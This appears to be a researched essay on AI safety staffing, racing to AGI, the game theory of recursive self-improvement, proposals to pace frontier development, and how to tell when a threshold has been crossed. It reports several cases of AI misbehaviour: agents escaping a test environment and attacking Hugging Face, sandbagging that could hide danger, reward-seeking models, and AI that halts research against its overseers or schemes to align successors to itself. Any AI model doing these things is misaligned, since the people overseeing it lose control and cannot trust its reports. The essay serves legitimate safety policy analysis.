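During the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter said about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running news summary. He counted the people who build guardrails, run evaluations, train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave, and investigate problems. Many of them work on today's products, so fewer than 200 are working on how to align much stronger models. If the company had 5,000 employees, 200 would be 4% of the staff.

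In July 2026, OpenAI folded safety back into its research division, and its head of safety left at the same time. It later split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. It had already dissolved two other safety teams, the superalignment team and one that studied readiness for advanced AI. Kolter said other teams had taken over some of the earlier work. Merging safety into research may bring safety researchers closer to the models they need to study, but it also makes safety's share of the effort harder to measure and easier to cut without outsiders noticing.

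The share of AI labour that goes to safety is even less clear. OpenAI wrote in September that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. These figures measure how long agents ran, not how much useful work they did. OpenAI sorted agent use by type of task, such as writing code or analysing experiments, but did not separate safety research from capability research.

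The share of staff working on safety is a poor substitute for this missing figure. If a tenth of the researchers work on safety but use half as many agents as the average researcher, safety gets only about 6% of the labour, counting people and agents together. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of agents a day, while the top tenth used more than $7,000, so one heavy user can use more than eleven typical ones combined. Safety's share of the labour therefore depends heavily on which teams the heavy users belong to.

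The best-known figure for computing power is still OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20%, which Kahn's sources say it never came close to keeping. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave no figure in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing only that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power, which would have given an outside figure, but Anthropic dropped the check.

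In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it allowed researchers to run the model only in more secure environments. According to data OpenAI published, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the workloads it analysed fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers made up about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. By these figures, total use fell by only about 2%.

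Slowing down one model does not automatically help safety research. The freed chips go to whoever has experiments ready, and at most companies that will often be capability researchers. A developer that wants a slowdown to benefit AI-driven safety research has to decide in advance where the chips will go.

### What racing does to safety research

The time safety researchers get depends on how fast their company and its rivals develop AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its competitors. They define AGI as AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking.

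If racing doubled the speed of AI development, each generation of AI would be replaced in half the time, so safety researchers could use it for only half as long. They would therefore have done less safety work by the time AI reached any given level of capability. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI systems from safety to capability. If the share of labour for safety halved as well, the safety work done with each generation would fall to a quarter.

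Racing also makes some completed safety work less useful. Much safety research consists of finding out whether a system is dangerous, for example by testing it for harmful abilities or looking for hidden objectives. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, there is little to gain from learning that a model is unsafe if the developer won't stop. Racing similarly weakens methods for getting useful work safely out of untrusted models, because most researchers expect these methods to fail above some level of capability.

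People who favour racing reply that slowing frontier development also slows safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research. But they think addressing many risks also requires laws, international agreements and institutional changes, which take time however good the AI is. Their arithmetic also still holds, because although a developer that moves at half the speed reaches each new model later, its safety researchers have had twice as long with all the earlier ones.

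The strongest argument for moving fast is that a leading developer can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose two developers each need six months per level, and one of them doubles its speed. It reaches the fourth level in 12 months, while its rival takes 24. Its safety researchers still get 24 months in total, as they would have without the race, but for the last 12 they have the strongest AI to help them. This would be an improvement if the fourth level were still safe to use.

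However, if the rival also doubles its speed, both developers reach the fourth level after 12 months with no time to spare, and safety researchers at both companies have lost half their time for no benefit. The plan therefore works only if the rival doesn't respond and the leader actually stops when it is ahead.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, because job candidates and customers reward those practices and competitors then copy them, but he accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. If so, a leader can sometimes be willing to make such sacrifices, but this is his own account, and it doesn't show how much extra time safety researchers got.

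The time available for safety work also depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, no developer can gain enough time by winning the race. If the safety problem instead needs only a few more months, a modest lead might be enough.

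### When it makes sense to start

People often describe the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each party does better by going ahead. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tests this description with a simple two-party game. Each party can start recursive self-improvement or not. Starting gives a party a benefit of 1 but also causes expected damage r, which falls equally on both parties.

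Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes do twice the damage of one. Starting a process then changes a party's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other party does, so each does better by starting if r is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. When r is above 1/2, that is less than the 0 each gets if neither starts. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. In Conitzer's example, r is 3/4, and each party gets −1/2 if both start. If r is 3/2, starting makes a party worse off, so neither should start even if the other does.

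Now suppose a second process adds no damage, because either every such process ends in disaster or none does. With r = 3/2, each party gets 1 − r = −1/2 if both start and 0 if neither does, but a party that holds back alone gets −3/2. Each party should therefore hold back if the other does and start if the other starts. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. The parties now face a coordination problem, since neither wants to start as long as it trusts the other not to.

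Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these two cases. One can fill in the gap by supposing that a second process adds a share s of the damage done by the first. The game then depends on r as follows:

| Damage added by a second process | Both gain if both start | Prisoner's Dilemma | Coordination problem | Starting never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first (s = 1) | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | never | r above 1 |
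| Half as much (s = 1/2) | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None (s = 0) | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |

A Prisoner's Dilemma and a coordination problem call for different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a party gains by breaking an agreement even if everyone else keeps it, so someone has to punish cheating. In a coordination problem, each party only needs good evidence that the others are holding back. If the risks are high and mostly shared, reliable ways of checking on rivals could be enough to stop a race.

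Disagreement about the risk can still ruin this. Suppose one party thinks r is 1/2, the other thinks it is 3/2, and the damage is the same whether one or both start. Once the optimist starts, the pessimist expects that its own choice won't affect whether the disaster happens, so its best response is to start too. One optimistic developer can therefore set off a race among others who all think racing is a bad idea.

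Conitzer compares AI developers to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant lights candles, the other loses little by doing the same, since the whole house will burn down if it burns at all. But it would be very odd for both to light candles when they could both leave them unlit. His best explanation is that they used to light tiny candles that never caused a fire, and carried on out of habit when only big ones were for sale. AI developers may likewise be treating recursive self-improvement as the next step in a competition they are used to.

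Conitzer's model leaves out an important motive for starting, which is to stop the other party from succeeding. He sets the value of the other party's success at zero and notes that a different number would not change his argument, because a party gets that value whether or not it starts too. But if starting can prevent that success, as people who favour racing believe, the harm of losing depends on a party's own choice and the reason to start is stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that a country's choice also affects whether its rival races at all, and that cooperation or deterrence can change what the rival does. They leave open whether a country should race if it were certain that its opponent would.

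### When slowing down helps most

Developers can probably slow down for only so long, because a company's lead runs out and its investors and the public may lose patience. This is the main reason to save a slowdown for the sweet spot, the period when AI can improve safety work enormously but can't yet take over. Suppose a developer can pause for six months. If it pauses when AI makes safety research twice as fast, it gets as much research done as it would in 12 months without AI. If it pauses later, when AI makes safety research eight times as fast, it gets 48 months' worth.

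This arithmetic holds only if the developer recognises the right moment to pause, which may be brief and which a sandbagging model could hide. Waiting too long could be much worse than pausing too early, and Carlsmith thinks early practice may make later slowdowns easier.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the idea of practising pauses. During limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks, staff saw it fail in ways the company's tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The pause came well before the model could do anything like take over the world, but the company still learned from it how to test the next model.

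OpenAI paused again that summer, after a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Most of the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models in that period went to testing the security and safety improvements. So a slowdown can move resources towards safety, at least when the company has an urgent problem to fix.

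Neither pause seems to have left OpenAI unable to stop again, since it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the training pause. Short slowdowns that respond to a definite problem may use up little of the patience that a long one would need. A developer could therefore practise with short ones now and still keep a longer pause for later, which would be better than waiting until the most dangerous moment to slow down for the first time.

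### Proposals for holding back the frontier

Several heads of leading AI companies now argue for slowing down, but they disagree about who should go first and what should trigger the slowdown.

In September, Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would slow down alone if it had to, promising to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*). Pachocki also thinks one company's restraint won't be enough and wants wider measures. According to Mowshowitz's summary, these include international coordination to make companies keep to formal safety standards. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes Pachocki's essay as a call for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

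The problem is that "as needed" leaves OpenAI to judge when the need arises, while it is also trying hard to speed up the research in question. Pachocki wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics but doesn't prioritize this, because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. This makes sense if AI will solve alignment in time. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have advanced recursive self-improvement, and its promise to stop will matter even more.

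Anthropic puts less weight on slowing down alone. In June 2026 it proposed a way for developers in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It compared this to nuclear arms control but acknowledged that AI is harder to police. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that chips have many other uses. The reward for cheating would also be enormous.

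Four months earlier, in February, Anthropic had given up its commitments to pause unilaterally. The two positions are consistent if the risk is mostly shared, since a company that stops alone then gives up the benefits without removing the danger. They fit poorly if each additional developer adds a lot of risk, because stopping alone then makes everyone somewhat safer. Anthropic also dropped a promise it could keep by itself, while the agreement meant to do better does not exist yet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the February decision in a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

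Amodei's essay in September argued for a slower pace so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it, that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves. Better audits could show when a slowdown is needed, but someone would still have to order one.

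In November, Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI in general. He still considers a full stop or pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. This wait could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

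Anthropic's rule allows it to use the new model for safety research during those two weeks. Safety researchers would then have the strongest model to themselves, but it would also be at its least tested, so they could give it only work they could check.

Two weeks is a very short time, though. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it. In his optimistic case, six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the dangerous level, so the two-week waits would add up to 12 weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the law Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days for each model, and six of those waits would add 12 to 18 months. If a new generation took three months to build, a two-week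 wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would double it.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would go further. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would restart only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan suits a coordination problem well because it gives China evidence that the United States is serious before asking it to stop. But if China values winning much more than it fears the risk, the early pause gives up part of a short American lead.

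In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that a pause would be a mistake because the country that paused would later resume from a worse position. He prefers controlling the pace but points out that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. Until someone does, supporters and opponents are arguing about an undefined policy, and governments may adopt a bad version in an emergency.

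Altman and Brockman tried to supply a definition. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a November 2026 story in The Next Web, they proposed that companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. As Pachocki had recommended, they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

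Perplexity is an attractive basis for a rule because it is a single number that companies already track. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company that reached the limit could also keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. This last objection is the most serious for safety, because reinforcement learning also seems to train models to pursue high scores. A badly chosen limit could therefore lead companies to build models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

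| Proposal | Who slows down | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, September 2026 | OpenAI alone if necessary, and others under common rules | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards are not good enough |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Several developers in several countries, each checking the others | Conditions agreed in advance |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Anthropic for now, and other frontier developers by law | Every new model that advances the frontier |
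| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Companies that accept the limits | A model reaching the next limit |
| Lifland, December 2026 | The United States first, then other countries by agreement | None, since the pause would start as soon as possible |

Amodei's waiting period has a practical advantage over most of the others because it applies automatically to every new frontier model, so no one has to decide first that a model is dangerous. But it also delays safe models, which creates constant pressure to keep the delay short.

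### Knowing when a threshold has been crossed

The other proposals depend on someone noticing in time that a model has become too capable for the available safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports show how hard this is, even for a company that is trying to do it. In February 2026 the company concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research.

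METR examined this argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as negative when summarising the results, an error that matters with so few answers. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the fact that nobody had reported the model automating an important field of research.

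This kind of evidence is reassuring about a model that people have already used for a while, but it comes too late to serve as a trigger. If the model had been dangerous, the same process would have revealed the danger only after months of use, including use inside the company.

METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Anthropic considered whether its models could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI research before that threshold is crossed, as in the bottleneck example.

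By August 2026, Anthropic's best tests of research ability had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). When a model passes nearly all the tests, its score no longer shows how far its ability exceeds them. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less confident than before. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

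METR's outside assessment in the autumn implies that the speed-up from AI is about 1.6 times, but it could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.1. If a doubling were the trigger for a pause, Anthropic would probably not have reached it, but the assessment does not rule it out. METR needed months of access to produce even this wide range, and the models kept improving during that time.

An independent review of the August report would have helped, since METR's February review had found real problems. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep Anthropic to its mission, had the power to ask for an outside review of the report but had not used it.

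When the uncertainty is wide, a developer must choose whether to stop only if the evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed, or to stop unless the evidence shows that it has not. With METR's range and a trigger at 2, the developer would continue under the first rule and stop under the second. A company in a race will be tempted by the first rule. The second is better when a mistake can't be undone, but it would require many more pauses.

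Experts don't yet agree on what to measure either. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The rest proposed conditions ranging from fixing security holes to deeply understanding how to align far more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because some were imagining a stronger version of today's AI, while others expected AI that people could no longer understand at all.

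He adds that a human approval step may not slow AI development much. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple computer program that labels a defendant high-risk, people will find it very hard to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

### Would AI slow itself down?

If people find it hard to know when to stop, the AI systems doing the research may know. Carlsmith pointed out that even a selfish AI would want its successors to share its goals. If alignment proved hard, such an AI might refuse to continue until it had a solution. This would protect people only if several other things also went right.

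The AI has to care about what happens after its own work is done. A model that mainly wants a high score on its current task does not, and the o3 experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce models roughly like this. Such a model will build a better successor if a grader rewards that.

An AI doing safety research also has to notice when there is a problem. Alignment research is hard for both AI and people to check, and a model can sincerely believe that a flawed method works, or wrongly assume that a successor trained the same way will turn out like itself.

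The AI also has to be able to stop the research. If it can do so against the wishes of the people in charge, they have already lost some control of it. If it can only advise them to stop, a company in a race can ignore the advice, retrain the model or give the work to another one. AI systems at rival companies would also face the same game that Conitzer describes for the companies. If one AI held back alone, a rival's AI might go ahead.

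Finally, the AI's reasons for slowing down have to match ours. A misaligned AI might pause only until it could align its successor to itself rather than to us. People would gain some time, but they would then face a stronger system that was more reliably misaligned.

Current models show little sign of this kind of caution. OpenAI found that the persistence of models trained for long tasks gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a small language model and then improve it, the AI readily tried all kinds of improvements. His test is weak evidence, because a tiny, harmless model gives an AI no reason to hesitate. But companies train their models to finish tasks, and an AI that slowed itself down would have to act against that training when its work mattered most.

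Developers could still ask their models how confident they are that the next generation will be safe. A warning from a capable model would be a good reason to pause, since most of the motives it might have acquired in training would favour carrying on. Reassurance would be much weaker evidence, because a well-aligned model, a mistaken one and a scheming one could all give the same answer.
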